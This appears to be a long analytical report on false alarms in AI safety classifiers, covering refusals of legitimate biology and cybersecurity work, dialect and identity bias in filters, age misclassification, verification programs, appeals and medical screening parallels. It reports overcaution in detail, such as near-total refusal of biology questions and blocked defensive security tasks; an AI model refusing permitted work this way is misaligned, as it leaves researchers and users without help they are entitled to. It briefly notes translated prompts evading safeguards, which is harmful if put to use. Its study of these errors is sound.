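When Fable 5 launched, its false alarms were spread unevenly across subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions tend to be harder than everyday ones, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. Still, a biologist who read that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback could not have known how often to expect one in their own work.

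The August classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but much of the benefit went to people who aren't professional biologists, such as students, clinicians and patients asking about lab results. After the change, Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development. Researchers probably saw a much smaller reduction, and their share of the remaining fallbacks probably rose.

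The benefit also depends on the product. If biology caused a share *s* of a product's fallbacks, and 85% of those biology fallbacks disappeared, the product's total fallbacks fell by *s* × 85%. Dividing the total fall by 85% gives biology's earlier share. This table uses assumed falls to illustrate the calculation.

| Product | Assumed fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before the change |
|---|---|---|
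| Claude.ai (chat) | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork (office tasks) | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code (programming) | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

With these figures, people who chat with Claude would see a third as many fallbacks as before, while programmers would notice little difference. The calculation also assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product, but Anthropic gives that figure only for all its products combined.

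A block can also do more damage on one product than on another. In the chat app, the fallback is automatic by default, but on the developer platform a blocked request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic says it charges customers for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but not for those its cyber classifier blocks at that stage. It says the biology charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The company also says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but a rate that is low across all users can still be high among biologists, who are charged for these blocks even when they are mistakes.

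Other developers' filters also interrupt biologists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on biosecurity screening, the task of spotting dangerous requests. The providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the agent's own assessment, and refusal rates on routine work varied widely between providers. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) also measured how often safeguards restrict legitimate biology work. The upper confidence bounds on that rate were 51.8% and 40.9%, far too high to confirm that the safeguards restrict mainly dangerous requests.

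*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 real prompts from a US cybersecurity competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analyzing malware and zero for reading logs.

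Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Students who said they were authorized, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements and sent the same requests again, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably caused some of the refusals. Prompts with both an attack term and a claim of authorization were refused 50% of the time, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of them.

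The study tested three models from 2024 and measured their own refusals, with no separate classifier. It also counted vague, generic advice as refusal, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. But defenders still have to discuss attacks in the same words that attackers use, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

### Dialect, language and identity

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether safety filters for image generators treat English dialects equally. They used a language model to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects, then ran every version through the same filters. The table shows results for two of the filters, the open-source NSFW-T and OpenAI's Moderation API.

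| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged, NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged, OpenAI | Harmful prompts caught, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

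NSFW-T flagged the same harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in Standard American English, but only half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter raised almost no false alarms in any dialect, though it missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of them.

NSFW-T's false-positive rate hardly changed when the researchers added enough typos to the standard prompts to move them as far from the originals as dialect did, by a numerical measure of meaning. Unfamiliar spelling therefore doesn't explain the false alarms, and a lack of dialect examples in training is a more likely cause. When the researchers trained a filter only on Standard American English, its false-positive rates differed between dialects by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, the gap was about 0.1 points. The main limitation is that no native speakers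 wrote or checked the dialect prompts.

A dialect can also make refusals less common. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Google's Gemma 3 to complete 2,219 sentence openings about politics, religion, race and gender. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others used dialect without stating an identity. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were White. Most of that difference disappeared when the instruction was in African American English.

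In the researchers' own audit, only 38 of the 1,743 responses they had counted as refusals were explicit policy refusals, and users who said they were White received the most of these, at 15. The other responses were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. This gives reason to doubt that aggressive safety filters are to blame, as the researchers claim. Gemma may instead have misread the task more often after certain introductions. A user who gets no answer is badly served either way, but adjusting a safety threshold would not fix a misunderstanding.

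The best-documented errors across languages are misses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little online text. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. False alarms also occur. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how classifiers can learn to raise the unsafe score because of non-Latin script alone, and its developers built their training data to remove this shortcut.

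A low false-positive rate in a language may only mean that the classifier doesn't work in that language. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares multilingual guard models and highlights the best false-positive rates only among models that catch at least half of harmful content. Without that condition, a model that never flagged anything would have the best rate.

Some models refuse benign prompts because they mention a group. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of prompts in a wholly benign set, and gives the example of a refusal to continue the text "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." According to the paper, comparing raw refusal rates between groups can mislead, because some groups appear more often in the toxic parts of a benchmark. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gaps for Llama-3-8B were at most 1.16 percentage points.

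Context matters most for slurs that a community has reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. No model reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The labelers assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, but a deployed classifier usually can't know whether the author does.

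Researchers reported this problem well before language models were used for moderation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the bias came from the human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in.

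### Adults mistaken for minors

Some services estimate a user's age and apply stricter rules to anyone who seems to be under 18. ChatGPT began doing this in January 2026, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. OpenAI lets adults correct a mistake by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

Minors are far more common than attackers, so a larger share of an age classifier's flags are correct, but the classifier also affects far more people. Suppose 10% of a million users are minors, and the classifier recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It restricts 90,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its flags are correct, compared with 1.8% for the hypothetical attack classifier. Because the label applies to the whole account, a wrong label affects every conversation until the user gets it changed.

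Young adults will probably be affected most, along with others who write about school or use the service at the same hours as teenagers. If 5% of the adults were under 21 and the classifier misjudged 40% of them, they would account for 18,000 of the 45,000 errors. Correcting mistakes about people in their fifties would lower the overall error rate without helping these young adults.

### Why error rates can't all be equal

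If groups of users have different base rates, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot have the same detection rate, false-positive rate and predictive value for every group, even though it seems reasonable to ask for all three.

The reason follows from the earlier formula for PPV. With *b* and *d* now standing for one group's base rate and detection rate, the ratio of false flags to correct ones is

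(1 − *b*) × FPR ÷ (*b* × *d*) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV,

and therefore

FPR = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × *d*.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in a study of tools that predict which defendants will reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and *d* but different values of *b*, the right-hand side differs, so their false-positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are trivial, such as a classifier that raises no false alarms.

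Suppose groups A and B each send a million exchanges. Group A's exchanges include 100 attacks and group B's include 10. An operator can make any two of the three rates equal across the groups, but not all three.

| Rates made equal | Group | Attacks caught | False alarms | Detection rate | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and FPR | A | 90 | 500 | 90% | 0.05% | 15.3% |
| | B | 9 | 500 | 90% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
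| Detection and PPV | A | 90 | 500 | 90% | 0.05% | 15.3% |
| | B | 9 | 50 | 90% | 0.005% | 15.3% |
| FPR and PPV | A | 9 | 500 | 9% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| | B | 9 | 500 | 90% | 0.05% | 1.8% |

If a classifier's detection rate and predictive value are equal across groups, innocent people in group A get ten times as many false alarms. Equalizing the false-positive rate instead of the detection rate, while keeping predictive value equal, avoids this disparity but misses 91 of the 100 attacks from group A.

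The identity doesn't justify every difference between groups. Nobody has shown that speakers of Chicano English ask for harmful images more often, and Kim and colleagues gave the NSFW-T classifier the same prompts in every dialect, so its higher false-positive rate for Chicano English was a defect.

### Which equality matters for blocks and for bans

When a classifier blocks answers automatically, groups should be compared by false-positive rate, because that is a harmless user's chance of being blocked. Losing an answer is equally inconvenient for that user whether 2% or 15% of other people's flags are correct. If the classifier is meant to protect users themselves, detection rates should be compared too. A suicide classifier that rarely flags anyone writing in Zulu spares those users interruptions but leaves those at risk without help.

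A separate threshold for each group could make the false-positive rates equal. That might be acceptable for professions, but for dialects or ethnic groups the operator would have to guess who belongs to which group and then treat identical words differently. Many users would find this offensive, and some laws may forbid it. Adding the missing examples to the training data avoids both the guessing and the unequal treatment.

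A ban is different because the operator has to be confident that this particular person did something wrong. Under the costs assumed in the previous section's example, a ban was worthwhile only if the flag had more than a 14% chance of being correct. If detection and false-positive rates are the same in both groups, a flag has a 15.3% chance of being correct in group A and a 1.8% chance in group B, so only flags in group A would justify a ban. The operator would then be banning people in group A partly because of what others in the group had done.

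Stronger evidence about the individual reduces this problem. If reviewers confirm 90% of real attacks and 2% of false alarms, as in the earlier example, 89% of confirmed flags are correct in group A but only 45% in group B. Requiring a second, equally good and fully independent review to agree would raise these figures to 99.7% and 97%. For bans, predictive value should exceed a high minimum in every group, even if it isn't identical across groups, because differences in base rates then hardly affect who loses an account.

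Predictive value by group is hard to check because it depends on correct labels, and reviewers who suspect a group may confirm its flags too readily. If they also read more of that group's unflagged traffic, they will find more attacks there and conclude that its base rate is high.

### Verification as a change in the prior

A stated purpose does little to distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal, since either can type "I'm authorized." *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that stated purpose alone is an unreliable basis for refusals, and instead judges a request by its technical content. One of its five criteria is how often legitimate users would make such a request, which is close to the base rate.

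Verification programs change the base rate by checking users' identities before they send requests. Suppose 100,000 defenders and 100 attackers want help with exploits, and a program accepts 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers.

| | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Verified | 80,000 | 5 | 0.006% |
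| Not verified | 20,000 | 95 | 0.47% |

Verification accepts 5% of attackers and 80% of legitimate users, so by Bayes' theorem the odds that an accepted user is an attacker are 16 times lower than before verification. In the previous section's example, a fallback was worthwhile when the probability of an attacker was above 0.02%. The operator should block these requests from users who haven't been verified and allow them from users who have.

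The 20,000 defenders who weren't admitted are now worse off. Attackers make up nearly five times as large a share of their group as before, so an operator that weighs false alarms against missed attacks the same way as before has good reason to treat the group more strictly.

Verification also makes a stolen account more valuable. OpenAI's program requires a government ID check, and since September 1, 2026 individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one return to the standard level of access. OpenAI doesn't expect its identification requirements to prevent all misuse, and also relies on its other safeguards.

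### What verified access costs

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | organizations and individuals | two days |
| Red Team | authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | organizations, up to 75 approved users | two weeks, but currently longer |
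| Specialized | testing critical systems such as power grids | organizations, up to 25 approved users | none set |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, except for internal work at organizations that already have an exemption. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also warns that its classifiers may still block some approved work.

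Two days is a long wait for someone under attack, and even in calmer conditions, applying may seem out of proportion to the task. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the ID check, the wait and the data retention, and finished the job with an open-weight model. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require the program, so the block was probably a false positive, and the engineer shouldn't have needed verification to get past it. This is one angry account from someone who had an alternative. Users who can't set up another model may leave the flaw unfixed.

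People without an institution have fewer options. A freelance penetration tester can apply as an individual, but only for Defense access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules keep out criminals who have just set up a company, but also honest people who have done the same. Users on the free plan aren't eligible.

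Life scientists depend even more on institutions. *BioTIER* (2026), a biology refusal benchmark, recommends giving some restricted content to verified scientific users with institutional oversight. It noted in July that nobody had systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to it. But *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) argued in November that only large corporations could get unfiltered models and researchers had no adequate substitute.

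Credentials are also weaker evidence in biology than in security. Someone capable of making a biological weapon is quite likely to be a trained scientist, and a state weapons program can supply a real institutional address. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development." If a verification program accepted 80% of legitimate biologists and 40% of dangerous ones, acceptance would only halve the odds that someone was dangerous. Verification could still justify more access for low-risk work, but the most dangerous requests would need further checks on the project.

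### When an appeal helps

Appeals help banned users more than users whose requests are blocked. Most people will rephrase a blocked request or go elsewhere long before anyone reads a complaint. Fable 5 users can report a wrongful block through a feedback button, which may improve a later classifier but doesn't get them an answer now. A week's wait is bad for a banned user, but a successful appeal still restores the account.

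An appeal can require identity documents too. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a policy that lets some users flagged for possible fraud verify their identity instead of immediately losing their accounts. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it can view these records to review an appeal but doesn't copy or store the images. People who have no valid ID, or who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, may be unable to use this option. An ID also doesn't prove that a flagged request was harmless.

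Appeals can make a fair system unfair. Suppose an operator wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two groups of equal size. In the first group, 60% appeal. In the second, where fewer people speak the operator's language or know they can appeal, 20% do. If reviewers overturn 90% of the wrongful bans they see, 460 people in the first group and 820 in the second stay banned. The operator could narrow this gap by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, and reversing every similar ban when it finds a mistake.

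## What do medical testing and screening teach about reporting errors?

Medical researchers have published error rates for far longer than AI developers have, and misleading studies led them to agree on what a report must disclose. Their checklists for single tests apply to safety classifiers with few changes. Their measures for screening programs, which test large numbers of people who feel well, apply less directly but address the harder problem of finding the cases a test missed.

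### What a test study has to disclose

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. The reference standard for a mammogram is often a biopsy, and for a safety classifier it is usually the judgment of a person who reads the exchange and applies the written policy. The checklist was first published in 2003, and *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it to 30 items. The table applies some of them to safety classifiers.

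| What STARD authors report | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| where, when and how they found the participants | which product, dates and users the exchanges came from, and how the researchers sampled them |
| the reference standard, and whether its assessors knew the test result | who labeled the exchanges, by which policy, and whether they could see the classifier's score |
| the threshold, and whether they fixed it in advance | the same, plus the traffic they used to set it |
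| how severe the disease was, and what else the people without it had | how skillful the attacks were, and how many benign requests were dual-use |
| how they handled indeterminate and missing results | what happened to exchanges the classifier failed to score or the labelers couldn't agree on |
| test results cross-tabulated with the reference standard | the four counts of the two-by-two table |
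| the precision of each estimate | confidence intervals |

The cross-tabulation is the most useful item because readers can calculate every other rate from its four counts, which they can't do from "90% detection" alone.

The way researchers count indeterminate results can change the reported detection rate. Suppose they send 100 test attacks, and the classifier flags 80, passes 10 and times out on the other 10. If they drop the timeouts, the detection rate is 89%. If the live service lets unscored exchanges through, the rate is 80%, and if it blocks them, the rate is 90%. But blocking unscored exchanges also blocks harmless ones. If scoring failed on 1% of the made-up service's traffic, the service would block about 100,000 harmless exchanges for that reason, about 20 times as many as the classifier's 4,910 false alarms.

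Few AI companies say whether their labelers knew the classifier's verdict. Reviewers who work through a queue of flagged exchanges know that each one looked suspicious, and some will find attacks that aren't there. An operator can prevent this by hiding the scores and mixing unflagged exchanges into the queue.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to AI systems with 18 new or modified items. One new item is whether the distribution of the condition in the test data matches its distribution among the people the test is meant for. A balanced jailbreak benchmark would fail on this point, but its authors would at least have to report the mismatch. Other additions cover fairness between groups and whether anyone can audit the system's stored outputs.

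Researchers have already applied STARD-AI outside medicine, going through the checklist item by item in *AUDIT-AI*, a plan for testing software that tries to detect AI-written text. Only a few entries, such as the severity of disease, didn't apply. For the item on how the test was developed, the researchers could write only that they had recorded the versions tested and that the vendors don't disclose how the software was developed. Anyone testing a commercial safety classifier from outside would probably have to write the same.

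Checklists improve reporting only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies published after the first STARD checklist reported an average of 1.4 more items than earlier studies. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. When one research team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, it left the entries for sample size, fairness, registration and data availability blank. Blank entries are still useful because they show readers omissions they might otherwise have missed.

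Reviewers who combine published studies use a companion tool, QUADAS, to judge how far to trust each one. In the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2*, they check, among other things, whether the researchers took a consecutive or random sample, fixed the threshold in advance, gave every patient the same reference standard and kept every patient in the analysis. Checking every patient against the reference standard prevents verification bias. In QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question and then judge each accuracy figure separately, according to the University of Bristol. Judging figures separately suits safety classifiers well, because one system card can contain both a sound false-positive rate from live traffic and a detection rate from a handful of old jailbreaks.

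### The very sick and the very healthy

Reviewers using QUADAS-2 also check whether a study avoided a case-control design, in which researchers recruit people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. This design tends to compare very sick people with very healthy ones. A test that easily tells these two groups apart may do much worse among ordinary patients, many of whom have mild disease or another illness that resembles it. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, known as the spectrum effect, in 1978.

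Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line. A case-control study leaves many of those people out. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One of two studies of the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopedic clinic. The other tested the general population. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with possible symptoms of a bacterial infection have one.

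| Source of the error rates | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Prevalence | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital study, among its own participants | 97% | 3% | 40% | 96% |
| Hospital study, recalculated for the doctor's patients | 97% | 3% | 10% | 78% |
| General population study | 72% | 8% | 10% | 50% |

All three predictive values belong to the same test. A paper that reported "96% of positive results are right" without giving the 40% prevalence would badly mislead this doctor. Adjusting for prevalence with Bayes' theorem lowers that figure to 78%, but it doesn't account for the further drop to 50%, which occurs because the test's error rates are worse on realistic patients.

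*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with designs that recruited everyone from one population.

For a safety classifier, blatant requests for nerve agent recipes are like very sick patients, and requests for pasta recipes are like very healthy ones. Almost any classifier will look good on a benchmark made up of these two groups, because it leaves out the toxicologist and the attacker who poses as one. The false-positive rate doesn't always get worse in deployment, though. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a test developed where disease is common typically has a lower detection rate, but also fewer false positives, when doctors use it where disease is rare. This may partly explain why Anthropic's exchange classifier refused a smaller share of production traffic than of WildChat.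 If so, a developer should worry more about the detection rate, which is also harder to check than the false-positive rate.

### How screening programs count

A screening program is responsible for every stage from the invitation letter to the final diagnosis, whereas a test study covers only one test. Breast screening programs have standard measures for each stage.

- The recall rate is the share of people screened whom the program calls back for more tests.
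- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened.
- Predictive value at recall is the share of recalled people who have cancer, and predictive value at biopsy is the share of biopsies that find cancer.
- Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

The two predictive values can differ widely. If a program recalls 1,000 women, sends 400 of them for a biopsy and finds 300 cancers, its predictive value is 30% at recall and 75% at biopsy. Many people would accept 700 unnecessary recalls for another X-ray but not 700 unnecessary biopsies. On the made-up service, the corresponding figures were 1.8% for the classifier's flags and 86% for the flags that reviewers confirmed. An operator who publishes only one of these figures should say which it is.

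The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, not the share of cancers detected. It rises when a program catches a larger share, but also when cancer becomes more common or when the program finds slow-growing tumors that would never have caused symptoms. Only interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one, show what the program missed. A developer's count of "attacks blocked" has the same weakness as the detection rate, because it doesn't show how many attacks got through.

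### The Swedish mammography trial

One study, which its researchers believe was the first randomized trial of AI in mammography screening, shows what these measures can do together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to recall.

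Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* trial. The researchers then had to wait two years for the interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table's interval cancer counts come from a news report, *Fewer hidden tumors?*, and agree with the published rates.

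| | AI support | Standard | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 338 (6.4) | 262 (5.0) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Predictive value at recall | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 82 (1.55) | 93 (1.76) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
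| Detection rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | |

The detection rate in the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with a 95% interval of 76.4% to 84.2%. The interval for standard screening is 68.9% to 78.3%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). AI support led to 83 more recalls, with 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false positives. Radiologists also did 44% less reading.

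The result for interval cancers is less certain than some of the coverage implied. The trial was designed to test whether AI support would keep any increase in the rate to 20% or less, and it met that target because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the data are also compatible with an increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

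Even the detection rates depend on what counts as a miss. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group 355, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly alike. Most of the difference is probably cancers in the standard group that neither screening nor symptoms revealed within two years. If the standard group had about 419 cancers, standard screening caught 63% of them instead of 74%. Some of the extra tumors found in the AI group might never have harmed anyone, but a two-year follow-up can't show how many. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that haven't spread into nearby tissue), but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in grade I, which usually grows most slowly.

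The 1.5% false-positive rate measures Transpara and the radiologists together, so it leaves out the software's false alarms that radiologists dismissed. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but 7.2% received one. It marked 1.2% as extra-high risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, although their instructions were to recall all of them except obvious false positives. A hospital that used the same software and recalled everyone who scored 10 would have a far higher false-positive rate.

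The software also failed to analyze 342 mammograms in the AI group. Those women received standard care, and the researchers kept them in the AI group's results because a real program would have such failures too. By the same reasoning, a developer whose classifier was switched off for some of its traffic, as Anthropic's was for its contractors, should count that traffic when it reports how much misuse its safeguards catch.

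The trial was limited to one brand of software and one type of X-ray machine in one country with low recall rates, and it did not record ethnicity. About 1 woman in 126 in the AI group had a known cancer, which is roughly 800 times the rate of attacks in the made-up service. A woman with cancer was about 55 times as likely to be recalled as a woman without it, so nearly a third of recalls were right. With one attack per 100,000 exchanges, the same error rates would make only about one flag in 1,800 right.

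### Many screens, and the people recalled

A false-positive rate per screen understates the chance that a woman screened for years will have at least one false alarm. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* reports that radiologists in the United States recall about 12% of women after a digital mammogram, and that only 4.4% of those recalled turn out to have cancer. Based on nearly 3 million screens from 903,495 people, the study put the chance of at least one false-positive recall over ten years of annual digital mammograms at 56.3%. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, it was 49.6%. Screening every two years lowered these figures to 38.1% and 35.7%, a larger reduction than switching to tomosynthesis achieved.

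If false alarms were independent, a woman with an 11.5% chance of one at each of ten screens would have about a 70% chance of at least one overall. The observed 56.3% is lower, probably in part because the same women are recalled repeatedly. An AI developer could likewise report the share of regular users who had at least one false alarm in a month or a year.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a false-positive recall does. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 Norwegian women for *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*. Eighteen months later, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammograms had been clear. Seven of the 126 called the false positive the worst experience of their lives, but most remembered it as one of many minor stresses. In Denmark, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) followed 272 women for three years in *Waiting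 time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*. The harm faded with time. Women who had waited months for the all-clear did not differ significantly from those who got it at once on a questionnaire designed for breast screening.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* contrasts European studies, which used questions written for breast screening and found lasting harm, with a US study, which used six general anxiety questions and found only a brief rise in anxiety. It also cites a British review in which distress lasted up to three years and depended on how invasive the follow-up tests were. An AI company that asks wrongly flagged users only whether they are "satisfied" could likewise miss a specific harm, such as a nurse no longer asking about overdoses.

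People's behavior after a false alarm is better evidence than what they say. In Gram's study, 98% of the women said they would attend another screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million screens in which 77% of women returned after a clear result, but only 61% did after a false positive that led to early follow-up, and 56% after two false positives in a row. In other data, attendance dropped by only about 3%, but women who didn't return had roughly three times the odds of an interval cancer. Some of that increase is automatic, since a woman who skips her next screen can't have her cancer found there. Still, false alarms can lead to missed cancers by discouraging women from returning. Similarly, a chatbot that answers every sad message with a crisis hotline number may lose the users who most need help.

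### Whether to screen at all

Justifying a screening program takes more than a test with good error rates. Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (World Health Organization, 1968) sets out ten criteria for screening. Only two concern the test, which should be suitable and acceptable to the population. Under the other eight, the disease should be an important problem with a recognizable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and screening should be ongoing.

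A classifier for weapons requests easily meets several of these criteria. The harm is important, and the "treatment", blocking the answer, works immediately and requires few resources. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI lacked an agreed policy on whom to treat, which here means whom to report to the police. Screening for users whose beliefs a chatbot may be distorting meets even fewer criteria. Researchers know little about how such conversations develop, and nobody has established which response helps, gaps that a better classifier would not fill.

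### Suicide prediction and a sepsis alert

Two medical prediction systems show how good test results can lead people to expect too much, though later work complicates both cases.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies covering 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most of the models ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.80 or more, but for deaths by suicide, most had a predictive value of 1% or less. The 2025 meta-analysis of likelihood ratios showed that more recent machine-learning models have the same problem.

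*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients in the US* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimates how accurate a model would have to be to justify acting on its predictions. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of patients, a program of brief follow-up calls would be worth its cost if the model caught at least 17% of suicide attempts. A course of therapy, which costs more, would require about 36%. The US Department of Veterans Affairs already runs a program in which clinicians contact the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk scores. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found that the program was associated with more outpatient care and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with a difference in suicide deaths. The study was not randomized, so other differences between patients could explain some of these results.

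Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. For every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and missed 44, and it raised about 159 false alarms.

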